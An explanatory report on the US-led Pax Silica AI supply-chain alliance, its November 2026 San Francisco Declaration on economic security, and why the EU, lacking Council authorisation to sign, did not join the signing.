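# The European dispute over the upgrade of Pax Silica, the US-led AI alliance, in November 2026

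## What Pax Silica is and how the EU came to join it

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping of governments, launched in December 2025, that coordinates the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI), from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. In November 2026 the Trump administration sought to widen it into a pact on economic security, which means protecting a country from harm done through trade, supply or technology dependence. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026), published three days before the planned signing, reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, a clash of terms over superintelligence, and risks to their regulatory autonomy, the freedom to make and enforce their own rules without another government's consent. The United States went ahead on 15 November, signing the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners.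 *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. The EU, which had joined Pax Silica less than five months earlier, did not sign.

### The AI supply chain

Before anyone can train an AI model, companies in many countries have to supply a long series of physical things.

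The supply chain starts with minerals. Silicon, the base of most chips, comes from silica, the main component of sand and quartz. Some chips also need gallium or germanium, and many magnets and motors need rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. China refines most of the world's supply of all of these, and it can restrict what it sells. In June 2026, SEMI Europe, the chip industry's European trade body, noted in its *EU Policy Brief* (2026) that China was tightening its exports of gallium and germanium. Washington and Brussels are both trying to rely less on China for rare earths, and Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) linked this shared aim to the EU's decision to join.

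Energy is the next requirement, since refineries, chip factories and data centres all use a great deal of electricity. Then come the machines that make chips. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a thin disc of silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced type. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis from a Spanish think tank, treats these machines as a bottleneck for the whole industry. Chip factories also depend on specialised chemicals and optics, where Japan is strong, as CEPA's *Pax Silica* points out. (CEPA is the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington.)

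American companies design most of the processors that run AI, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Data centre operators install those processors by the thousand and wire them together to work as one very large computer. Developers train their models on these computers by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until it handles text, images or other data well. Other companies build products on the models.

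No country has all of this at home. The United States leads in chip design and in models, but it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Europe has ASML but buys its AI processors mostly from American firms. China has the minerals and a strong AI industry, but Dutch export controls (laws that require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad) keep ASML's most advanced machines out of its factories. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Christopher Landau, the US Deputy Secretary of State, argued that trusted partners together are stronger than any centrally planned economy (Focus Taiwan, 2026). That is a fair argument for cooperating. But the same dependence also explains why partners bargain hard with one another, because a government that controls one step can withhold it from friends as well as rivals.

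### The launch in December 2025

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington under Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes him as the project's architect. Officials called it the department's flagship effort on AI and supply chain security. In a statement quoted in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), they argued that the present century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it", where "compute" means processing power. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral from which silicon is made, on the pattern of Pax Romana and Pax Americana.

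Sources date the founding to either 11 or 12 December, and there is evidence for both dates. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) is dated the 11th. A photograph in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* shows Helberg and Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, at a signing that day, and the caption identifies the document as the Pax Silica Declaration. The summit itself took place on the 12th. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), a page for an event with Helberg, gives that date for the signing by all seven founders.

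Sources also disagree about who those founders were. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the governments that signed at the launch. The Elcano Royal Institute also counts both as founding members, and CEPA counts the UAE. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, lists the Netherlands, the UAE and Israel as taking part without signing.

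A State Department statement from a month later settles most of this. When Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, the department welcomed it alongside the existing signatories. According to MeriTalk, a US technology news site, the statement listed these, besides the United States, as Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. That makes seven founders, with Qatar eighth. The Netherlands and the UAE are missing because they had only attended the summit, and both signed later. Israel is on the list, so BowerGroupAsia was either wrong about Israel or right only about the day of the summit.

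The EU attended the December meeting as a guest, together with Taiwan, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Taiwan's position is the oddest, because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips but has never signed the declaration. Instead it issued a separate joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* judges that Washington could not secure the AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation.

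### What the founding declaration commits signatories to

The Pax Silica Declaration is about 500 words long. Its signatories state an intention to:

- work together on each layer of the chain, from minerals, energy and transport up to chips, networks, AI models and software;
- reduce "excessive dependencies" and build ties with suppliers who follow fair market practices;
- respond to non-market practices, including overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices);
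- strengthen investment security, which in practice means checking foreign investors for security risks;
- cooperate in enforcing their own policies that protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control";
- build trusted networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres.

They also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

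In almost every sentence, the signatories only recognise, believe, encourage, seek or understand the importance of something. The text has no budget, deadline, secretariat or dispute procedure, and it doesn't define sensitive technology or critical infrastructure. On this evidence, it is hard to dispute CEPA's complaint that the commitments are vague and the membership criteria unclear. For a government nervous about signing, though, the vagueness was reassuring. The clause on enforcement refers to the signatories' "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules and agrees only to cooperate in applying them.

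The declaration does not name China. US officials said at the launch that the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Few observers accepted this. Overcapacity, dumping and non-market practices are the standard Western complaints about Chinese industrial policy, and CEPA reads the initiative as a response to China.

### From seven signatories to 25

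The UAE followed Qatar in January 2026 as the ninth signatory. India signed next, in February, on the last day of the AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting that it was hosting. It had been absent from the December launch, and Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recalls concern that it had missed a chance to work with like-minded countries. According to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (2026), India added chip designers, capacity to process critical minerals, and political weight as a member of the Quad, its partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

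The Philippines joined in April and offered a 4,000-acre zone on the island of Luzon for AI-related industry. Two EU members, Sweden and Finland, also signed before June. GovConExec, which covers US government contracting, counted a dozen signatories when Sweden joined, and quoted Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, on the gains for Swedish competitiveness and technical expertise. That count included Greece, but other accounts say Greece joined in June, so the date it signed remains unclear.

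The largest group of members joined in the last full week of June, around a second summit in Washington. Helberg told the audience that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign within days. Jewish Insider reported that, by Helberg's count, this brought the total to 22. Other counts are slightly higher. The State Department's list showed ten new signatories that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the Asia Society put the membership at 24 by the summit. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, gives 25 by August.

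The Netherlands brought more to the alliance than any other new European member, because of ASML. Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) says the country joined for economic security, for resilience from raw materials to finished product, and because of its leading place in the chip sector. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed in Washington on 24 June. The visit also showed that the signature settled little between the two governments. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* describes Dutch worries about proposed US legislation that would make it hard for ASML even to service machines it had already delivered to China.

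Some governments came to Washington but did not become full members. Estonia became an observer on 25 June, according to Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), and signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text favouring pro-growth AI policy over strict regulation. Thirty-five governments signed the statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Figures well above 25 for the size of Pax Silica usually come from confusing the two texts.

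### How the EU came to sign

The European Commission is the EU's executive body and negotiates with other countries on the EU's behalf. The governments of the 27 member states, acting through the Council of the EU, decide what the Commission may negotiate and sign.

The Commission's first request for permission to open talks, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026), went to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels on 27 March 2026 and concerned only a "non-binding instrument". Most governments were in favour, but the ambassadors gave no approval that day because France would have voted against, as Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* reported. France and several other governments wanted to know who would run the initiative, how it related to the G7 group of large advanced economies, and whether it could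 weaken the EU's control over its own rules.

While the EU delayed, individual member states were joining by themselves. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* describes mounting pressure on Brussels to join collectively, with Germany, Italy and the Netherlands arguing for a united front towards Washington. Some governments feared that the United States might try to divide the member states. The Elcano Royal Institute similarly worried that US strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. This fear of division strengthened the case for joining, because the EU would have more influence inside the grouping than outside it if Washington was going to sign up European countries one at a time.

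To win over the doubters, the Commission put questions to the State Department and then gave the Council a written statement, described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission stressed that the declaration was not legally binding and that EU participation would not affect the bloc's regulatory autonomy, its rules on export controls and foreign investment, or the division of powers between Brussels and the capitals. The Americans had confirmed that Pax Silica would complement the G7's work and not replace it. The Commission also promised to report to the Council regularly and to seek its guidance on future meetings, their outcomes and "any change regarding the substance of the initiative", a category that includes the text Washington put forward in November.

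These assurances satisfied the ambassadors, who approved EU participation on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026), and left formal adoption to a Council meeting on 8 June. A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign for the EU. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the signature two days later.

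Regnier's explanation, in Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026), was mainly that the EU had to secure its semiconductor supply for the sake of its resilience, technological progress and economic security. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) adds better coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. It also presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty, the aim of controlling, or being able to replace, the technology it depends on. The Commission had published a package of measures on technological sovereignty on 3 June, the day the ambassadors gave their approval, including Chips Act 2.0, a plan to make Europe's chip supply more resilient.

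The Commission also wanted to be sure that Washington would let Europeans buy American AI chips, since their trade agreement with the United States calls for them to buy at least $40 billion worth. It told the Council that it was joining Pax Silica on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed access to advanced semiconductors, and that it would ask the United States to confirm this access "without any export restrictions". The guarantee rested on the trade deal because the Pax Silica Declaration contains only a promise to "endeavor" to provide access, which a government could keep while still refusing a particular export licence. Membership could offer the EU a place among the trusted partners to whom that promise applies, and a seat at the meetings where Washington would propose the next steps.

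## What the San Francisco Declaration says

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on Sunday 15 November 2026, at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened in San Francisco. The State Department described the result as "a working partnership with a common baseline and a path to act on it". The baseline is an agreed description of the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, and the path is a plan for five working groups.

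The signatories start from two ideas, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which carries a detailed summary by the Indian news agency ANI. They agree that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that countries have to coordinate to protect the supply chains behind Super Intelligence. (This is the Trump administration's chosen term, and a footnote gives it the meaning "artificial intelligence" for some participants.)

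They then describe two categories that need protecting. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, know-how, components and manufacturing capabilities that these supply chains depend on. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. Both categories are very broad, which was one of the European complaints.

Other clauses cover what governments should do. The signatories want to reduce excessive dependencies through diversified and trusted supply chains. They also want to address economic coercion, the use of trade or supplies to force a decision on another government, and call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies. They stress access to new technology on mutually beneficial terms, protection for private investment, and fair conditions for innovation. They affirm that safeguarding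 all this is "a shared endeavour" in which they take part as "aligned partners".

### Economic security

In the declaration, economic security mostly means protection from the harm that trade and technology can cause, rather than growth or jobs. The signatories list several ways this harm can arise.

A hostile actor can steal a technology, obtain it through an illicit transfer, or acquire it. The declaration's description of sensitive technologies refers to military and intelligence advantages, since a rival government that gets the design of an advanced chip, for instance, might use the chip in weapons or surveillance systems. The description also refers to undue economic leverage, the power one country gains over another by controlling something the other can't easily replace. For example, a Chinese refusal to sell gallium would hurt chip makers abroad even if nobody had stolen anything.

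The signatories worry about the disruption, degradation and hostile control of infrastructure, and about the exposure of data. A single port could face all four. A cyberattack might stop the cranes, or neglect might slow them down. A foreign owner might favour its own country's cargo, or an operator might read the shipping records and learn which companies supply which factories.

These dangers call for different remedies. A second supplier helps against a gallium embargo but not against theft, which calls for better computer security. By putting the dangers under one heading, the signatories can treat mining projects, port ownership and chip exports as parts of the same problem. Helberg had made the positive version of this argument in June. In a post about a meeting with Israeli and Emirati officials, quoted by Jewish Insider, he wrote that Pax Silica was showing that "shared supply chains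 builds shared economic security".

The link to national security matters because governments will take steps for defence that they would not take for ordinary trade, such as paying more for a mineral from a friendly country or blocking a profitable takeover. World Trade Organization rules also let members set aside some of their normal commitments to protect essential security interests. But the link can be applied very widely, because almost any large port or software platform matters to somebody's AI supply chain. A government that has accepted it will find it harder to tell an ally that a dispute over a supplier is purely commercial.

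### What changed from the founding declaration

The San Francisco Declaration differs from the Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025 mainly in how the signatories connect economic security to national security, how closely they describe what needs protecting, and what they plan to do next. News reports described the new text as an upgrade that took Pax Silica into economic security, which is only partly right because the December declaration already used the phrase "economic security" four times.

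| Subject | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Signatories intend to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation" | They agree that economic security is fundamental to national security |
| Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | One mention, with no definition | A description of each, including the harm that its loss or misuse could cause |
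| National protection policies | They understand the importance of cooperating on enforcement | They call for stronger enforcement |
| Pressure from other countries | Non-market practices, overcapacity and dumping | Non-market practices, supply disruption and economic coercion |
| Access to technology | They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range | They stress mutually beneficial access |
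| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super Intelligence, with a footnote |
| Follow-up | None | Five proposed working groups |

The most important addition is a test for which technologies to protect. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or hostile acquisition would give someone a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage, or put national and economic security at risk. In December the signatories could all support protecting sensitive technologies while each had a different list in mind. They now share a test, though officials can still disagree about whether a particular machine or program meets it.

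The declaration also refers to economic coercion, in which a supplier withholds goods to get its way, whereas overcapacity and dumping are complaints about goods that are too cheap and too plentiful. China's tightening of gallium and germanium exports fits the description of coercion.

It is harder to say what the signatories dropped. The founding text had a strong commercial side, with passages on mobilising private finance, renewing older industries, opening new markets, and building fibre-optic cables and data centres. These passages have no direct counterpart in the ANI summary, which is mostly about protection. But some of the commercial side remains, since two of the five working groups deal with innovation and the use of AI.

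Buyers of American chips would look most closely at the change in wording on access to technology. The December promise to "endeavor" was weak, but it described something suppliers would try to do for their partners. The San Francisco Declaration's phrase "mutually beneficial" suggests an exchange, in which each side may judge whether it is getting enough in return.

The State Department's larger claim is that protection has become a joint responsibility. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, also emphasised the agreement to treat safeguarding as a shared endeavour, and placed it in the context of competition with China. Under the December text, a government could regard a leak from a partner's chip factory as that partner's problem. The new text includes the line "the security of each participant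 is strengthened by the vigilance of all", so a weakness in one country becomes a legitimate concern for the other nine.

The clause marks a real change in stated attitude, but it gives no government a specific task. A fuller version of shared responsibility might require signatories to warn one another about suspicious buyers, or to refuse a sale that a partner had already refused on security grounds. The working groups would have to develop any such arrangement.

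### The five working groups

The signatories have proposed the groups and given each a subject. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not specify how the governments will carry out their commitments. The description below of each group's possible output is therefore an inference from its subject and from earlier Pax Silica projects.

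**Pro-innovation policy frameworks.** This group would probably build on the AI Opportunity Statement of June. It could write model rules for AI companies or joint recommendations on which kinds of regulation to avoid. Of the five groups, it is the most relevant to European concerns about regulatory autonomy, because recommendations against strict regulation could easily become criticism of the EU's AI Act.

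**Use of AI in key industries.** Members could run joint trials of AI in factories, hospitals or power grids, and publish advice for public bodies that want to buy AI systems. This work looks uncontroversial, though faster adoption among partners would probably bring new customers to American companies, which lead in AI models.

The **supply chain cooperation** group covers the whole "stack", from minerals to software. It could sensibly start by mapping which countries and companies depend on a single supplier. Governments could then decide where to share the cost of a new refinery, build a stockpile, or warn each other of shortages. This group probably has the most to offer a country that fears a gallium embargo.

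**Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs.** "Safe harbour" here seems to mean a place, rather than its usual legal sense of a rule that shields companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the subject as secure hubs for investment and supply, and the Philippine zone on Luzon is an obvious model. The group could agree on common conditions for such zones, including who may invest in them and how quickly goods may clear customs.

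**Technology security and resilience.** This group could set security standards for data centres, share reports of attempted theft, or compare methods for checking buyers. It is also where someone is most likely to propose a common list of technologies that need an export licence. The signatories have not agreed to write such a list, but they could start from their shared description of sensitive technologies.

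### What a non-binding declaration can do

Neither Pax Silica text is legally binding. Radar Digital describes the San Francisco Declaration as political cooperation and notes that it creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The declaration also contains no common control list and sets up no joint export regime. Any specific measures will depend on later decisions by the participants.

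A government can sign a political declaration quickly and ignore it without breaking any law. Governments that join a treaty, however, consent to be bound by it under international law and must carry out its terms in good faith. They can't excuse a breach by citing their own domestic law, and the other parties may demand a remedy. Because the consequences are serious, joining usually takes time. A treaty in the American constitutional sense, for instance, needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

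The Wassenaar Arrangement is a more revealing comparison. This group of 42 countries, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It isn't a treaty either, but it has two detailed control lists, with technical thresholds that define which machines, materials and software they cover. Members put the lists into their national laws, and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. They also tell one another about certain refusals, and about approving a sensitive sale that another member recently turned down.

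The San Francisco Declaration neither requires export licences nor bans sales. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a chip-making machine to a buyer the US government distrusts. If the machine is on the Wassenaar dual-use list, the company needs a licence, because South Korean law implements that list. The South Korean government may still grant the licence, though it might have to report the decision. If a treaty banned the sale, approving it would put South Korea in breach of international law. Under the Declaration, American diplomats could appeal to the shared endeavour and argue that the machine is a sensitive technology, but the South Korean government could still approve the sale.

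A non-binding text can still have large effects if governments write it into their own law. The EU, for example, copies the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list into a regulation that binds every European exporter. The San Francisco Declaration contains nothing precise enough to copy, which is a greater weakness than its non-binding status.

Washington has reasons to want a new forum. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so updates to its export control lists can stall. Four of the ten San Francisco signatories (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) are not members of Wassenaar, although some of them follow its lists voluntarily. A small group of friendly governments could agree on controls for new AI technology much faster and include Gulf states that are buying large numbers of advanced chips.

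Even without a list or a court to enforce it, the declaration may influence what governments do. Officials can cite it when they ask a partner to reconsider a port sale, and companies may treat it as a warning about which suppliers will cause them trouble later. It also provides wording for the next agreement. Sensitive technologies got a passing mention in December 2025 and their own description in November 2026, and a list could follow.

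In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America, Bean records complaints that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, although he thinks it is the best placed of its kind. European governments, by contrast, worried that the text might constrain them. The two complaints are compatible because a signatory gets no enforceable right to American chips or to help against an embargo, but accepts language that a stronger partner can use in an argument.

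### The money

Reports about the declaration mention a $250 million fund and $50 million for a system to verify cargo in Panama. Both plans are older than the declaration, and the ten governments did not pledge either amount in San Francisco.

On 23 March 2026, Helberg said the United States would contribute $250 million to the fund, an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala would be among the other participants. He also mentioned as much as $1 trillion, but that is the total these investors manage, and they have not promised to put it into Pax Silica.

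The formal announcement came three days later and was more cautiously worded. The State Department wrote that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million from foreign assistance funds, in a passage quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Normally, Congress appropriates American public money, a department commits it by signing a grant or contract, and the department then pays it out. An intention to allocate money comes before the commitment and payment, and may come before the appropriation. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million had been appropriated, committed or paid out.

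The cargo project, which the State Department calls the Silicon Highway, is further along and is the clearest example of what Pax Silica might do in practice. A shipment of chips would carry a cryptographic record, a digital seal that makes tampering easy to detect. Software would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and other shipping records to estimate the shipment's risk. Goods that qualified as reliable would clear customs faster, leaving inspectors more time for other shipments.

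The platform is partly meant to stop smuggling. Malay Mail (2026) explains that Washington restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China and wants to prevent them from getting there through other countries. The request for proposals presents the platform as an alternative to the logistics systems of "strategic competitors", though it doesn't mention Beijing. The system could help enforce American export controls in foreign ports without a joint export regime. Panama's customs service would still make its own decisions under its own law. Even so, Bureaucracy Times raises fair questions about who would see the data, how companies could correct mistakes, and what would happen to firms that failed to qualify as trusted shippers.

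The US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), the official notice dated 1 July, invited large companies to apply by 20 August for three expected awards of between $1 million and $50 million each. The field for total funding is blank, which suggests that the $0 total in a listing found by Bureaucracy Times reflects missing data and not a decision to spend nothing. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* reported the department's 12 August announcement that it "seeks to commit up to $50 million", again working with Congress.

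The project's pilot is in Panama, but in its *Questions and Answers* (2026) the US State Department told applicants to plan also for a second phase in other Pax Silica countries. Bureaucracy Times reports that the $50 million would cover both phases. This money is probably part of the $250 million rather than additional to it. According to the July notice, the project draws on foreign assistance from the "Pax Fund", which the name suggests is the Pax Silica Fund.

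By 17 November, two days after the signing, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award or that work had begun, though it cautioned that a failed search doesn't prove there was no award. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, in a statement on the 2027 budget that doesn't by itself have the force of law.

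## Who may sign for the EU, and why it missed the signing

The EU missed the San Francisco signing because the European Commission had permission to negotiate but not to sign. EU law requires a separate decision for each, even for a non-binding text, and the member states had apparently approved only the negotiations by 15 November 2026.

### The events of November 2026

The United States wanted governments to endorse its wider version of Pax Silica at the retreat in San Francisco on Sunday 15 November. It is unclear when Washington first sent a draft to Brussels. On Wednesday 11 November the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate with the Americans on the EU's behalf, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026, roughly "US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration, EU prepares to follow"), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. The article retells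 reports by Euronews and the Financial Times, so it is second-hand evidence for the date, but EU procedure does call for this step.

The next morning Euronews reported the European objections. Guancha does not name the countries that raised them. It mentions France only for its earlier reservations about the founding declaration, so there is no good basis for attributing the November objections to France.

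The member states let the talks begin despite these concerns. That makes sense if the objectors wanted to change the draft, since the EU could get changes only by negotiating, and they would still have a chance to refuse the result.

The United States and its nine partners signed on the Sunday. Britain was the only European country to sign, and the EU itself did not. According to Guancha, the Commission did not get authority to sign in time because the EU had not finished its internal coordination. This is plausible, since only two working days separated the decision of 11 November from the weekend of the ceremony. In that time the Commission would have had to settle the wording with Washington and get the 27 member governments to approve it.

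Bean counted 24 member countries in Pax Silica by the summer, besides the EU and Taiwan, so 14 countries, not all of them European, did not sign either. The ten that signed in San Francisco were the first ten to sign the founding declaration, from the seven founders to India in February. Later members, such as the Philippines, Panama and Sweden, did not sign. As the name "Founders Retreat" suggests, the State Department may have planned the ceremony mainly around early members, so it would be a mistake to treat the absence of Finland or Greece, for example, as a protest. The Commission's case is different, because Guancha gives a specific reason for its absence, which implies that it could have signed if the member states had allowed it.

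### Why the Commission cannot sign on its own

For a binding treaty, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Council to authorise the negotiations, then the signature, and then the final conclusion, often with the European Parliament's consent. The EU treaties contain no such procedure for non-binding texts, and both Pax Silica declarations are non-binding.

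The rules for these texts come instead from the general division of work in the Treaty on European Union. Under Article 16 the Council makes policy, and foreign ministers meeting in the Council plan the EU's action abroad. Under Article 17 the Commission carries out policy and represents the EU externally, except in the common foreign and security policy. Signing a declaration could be a policy decision, which belongs to the Council, or a way of representing a policy the Council has already made, which belongs to the Commission.

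The Council and the Commission disputed this point in *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), a case about Swiss money for Croatia that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2016.

Switzerland is outside the EU but has access to much of its single market. In 2006 it agreed to offer one billion Swiss francs to the ten countries that had joined the EU in 2004. The Swiss said that constraints particular to their country prevented a binding agreement, so the two sides used a non-binding memorandum. A Swiss minister, the Commission and the President of the Council signed it. In 2008 the two sides signed an addendum in the same way to cover Bulgaria and Romania.

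Croatia was next. In December 2012 the Council invited the Commission to "engage in the necessary discussions" with the Swiss, who offered 45 million francs over five years. On 3 October 2013 the Commission approved the new addendum and authorised two of its members to sign. National governments objected at meetings on 15 and 23 October, and on 31 October their officials drafted a decision under which the President of the Council would sign too. The two Commission members signed anyway on 7 November, twelve days before the Council formally adopted that decision. In December the Council took the Commission to court, and ten member states intervened on the Council's side.

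The Council and the Commission agreed that the addendum was not binding but disagreed about who could approve its signature. The Commission argued that the Council had set the policy in 2012, when it decided that Croatia's money should follow the same calculations as the earlier contributions, and that the result matched that policy. It considered the Council's complaint purely procedural and the signature an ordinary act of external representation that needed no further approval.

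This argument was reasonable, because asking 27 governments to approve the same thing twice takes time, and a negotiator who has followed instructions on a non-binding text has not obviously taken power from them.

The judges rejected it. They found that the Council's 2012 decision allowed the Commission to hold talks but not to sign the resulting text. The Commission's power to represent the EU abroad did not allow it to sign either. Deciding whether to sign requires assessing the EU's interests in its relations with the other country, and the judges classed that assessment as policy-making whether or not the text is binding.

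They also explained why the Council's earlier assessment was not enough. Nobody can know the exact content of an agreement until negotiations end, and the Council must then be able to judge whether the actual text still serves the EU's interests. The Commission therefore needs the Council's approval before it signs, even if the text matches the negotiating instructions.

Unlike the Swiss addendum, the San Francisco Declaration commits no money and sets no deadline, so a lawyer for the Commission could try to argue that the ruling doesn't cover it. The judges described the amount and duration of the Swiss contribution as essential parts of EU policy, but they gave this only as an additional reason, after the general one, so the ruling doesn't depend on it. The declaration also contains plenty of policy that governments can disagree about, such as the link between economic and national security.

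The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until the Commission could replace it, because a sudden cancellation might have seriously harmed relations with Switzerland. By then Switzerland and Croatia had signed their own agreement on the programme. If the Commission had signed in San Francisco without permission, a court might likewise have let the signature stand when it ruled two or three years later. The greater harm to the Commission would have been political, because it depends on the same governments for every later permission and had promised in June to consult them about changes to Pax Silica.

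### Permission to negotiate and permission to sign

The Council's lawyers quickly turned the judgment into a working rule. Their note to the ambassadors, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2016), concludes that the Council must give explicit authorisation to open negotiations on a non-binding text and separate explicit authorisation to sign it. The ruling dealt directly only with the signature. The lawyers inferred the need for permission to negotiate from a passage where the judges mention the Council's decision to open talks. They were advising the Council, which had won the case.

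Three of their other conclusions matter for Pax Silica:

- The rule covers texts with several partners, as well as those between the EU and a single country.
- It applies whether a text is presented as an act of the EU or of one institution, so the Commission can't avoid it by signing in its own name.
- A decision to open talks has to specify the partners and the subjects.

On this reading, the June approval of the founding declaration could not cover the November text. The partners were similar, but the November text was a new document with new subjects, including economic coercion and a description of critical infrastructure.

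The Commission seems to accept the system in practice. When the Commission first asked to discuss Pax Silica in March 2026, the Council of the EU listed the request as "NBI (1st step)", where NBI stands for non-binding instrument. After the June signature, the Commission's spokesperson called the Council's mandate "crucial", Adnkronos reported.

Both permissions can be granted quickly. Ambassadors negotiate the substance for their governments, and ministers from any policy area can then confirm the result. In March, agriculture and fisheries ministers were due to endorse the Pax Silica decision three days after the ambassadors met, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expected to receive green light from Member States*. Governments can also vote in writing, without waiting for ministers to meet. In spring 2026, the ambassadors prepared permission to sign a memorandum with the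 United States on critical minerals and agreed to use this written procedure, according to a Council of the EU record.

When governments disagree, however, the process can be slow. The ambassadors failed to approve the March request because France opposed it. Officials discussed it again on 16 April but still could not set a date for a decision, although Brussels and Washington had hoped to formalise the EU's participation in mid-May, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica—no new date for green light from EU27*. The ambassadors agreed on 3 June, nearly ten weeks after their first attempt. That request concerned a short declaration that had been public since December, whereas in November they had four days and a text still under negotiation.

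The voting rule may also have mattered. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which for most proposals means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Some decisions, including most on foreign and security policy, need unanimity. In March, France's expected vote against was enough to postpone the decision. Either the governments believed it needed unanimity, or they had a qualified majority and chose not to overrule France on a sensitive question. If they took the same approach in November, a single unsatisfied government could have kept the Commission away from the ceremony.

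The Commission needed two permissions from the Council before it could sign. That requirement only partly explains the delay, because a united Council could probably have given both within days, but the Council had not agreed on the text.

The drawback of this system is that Washington can set a date the EU is unlikely to meet and then go ahead with everyone else. But the system also protects governments that have doubts. They can let the Commission try to improve a draft without committing themselves to the outcome, and a Commission negotiator can truthfully tell the Americans that the Council may not approve a text without certain changes.

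### Why member states can sign separately

Germany did not have to wait for the Commission, because a national government can sign a political declaration about the matters it controls. The EU has only the powers that its members have given it, and the subjects in the San Francisco Declaration fall only partly within those powers. Trade policy belongs to the EU, while national security remains each member state's own responsibility. Export controls are mixed, because an EU regulation lists the goods that need a licence and national authorities decide whether to grant one. Both the EU and its members therefore have a reason to take part.

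Some member states had signed the founding declaration individually, although the Commission wanted them to join as a bloc, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

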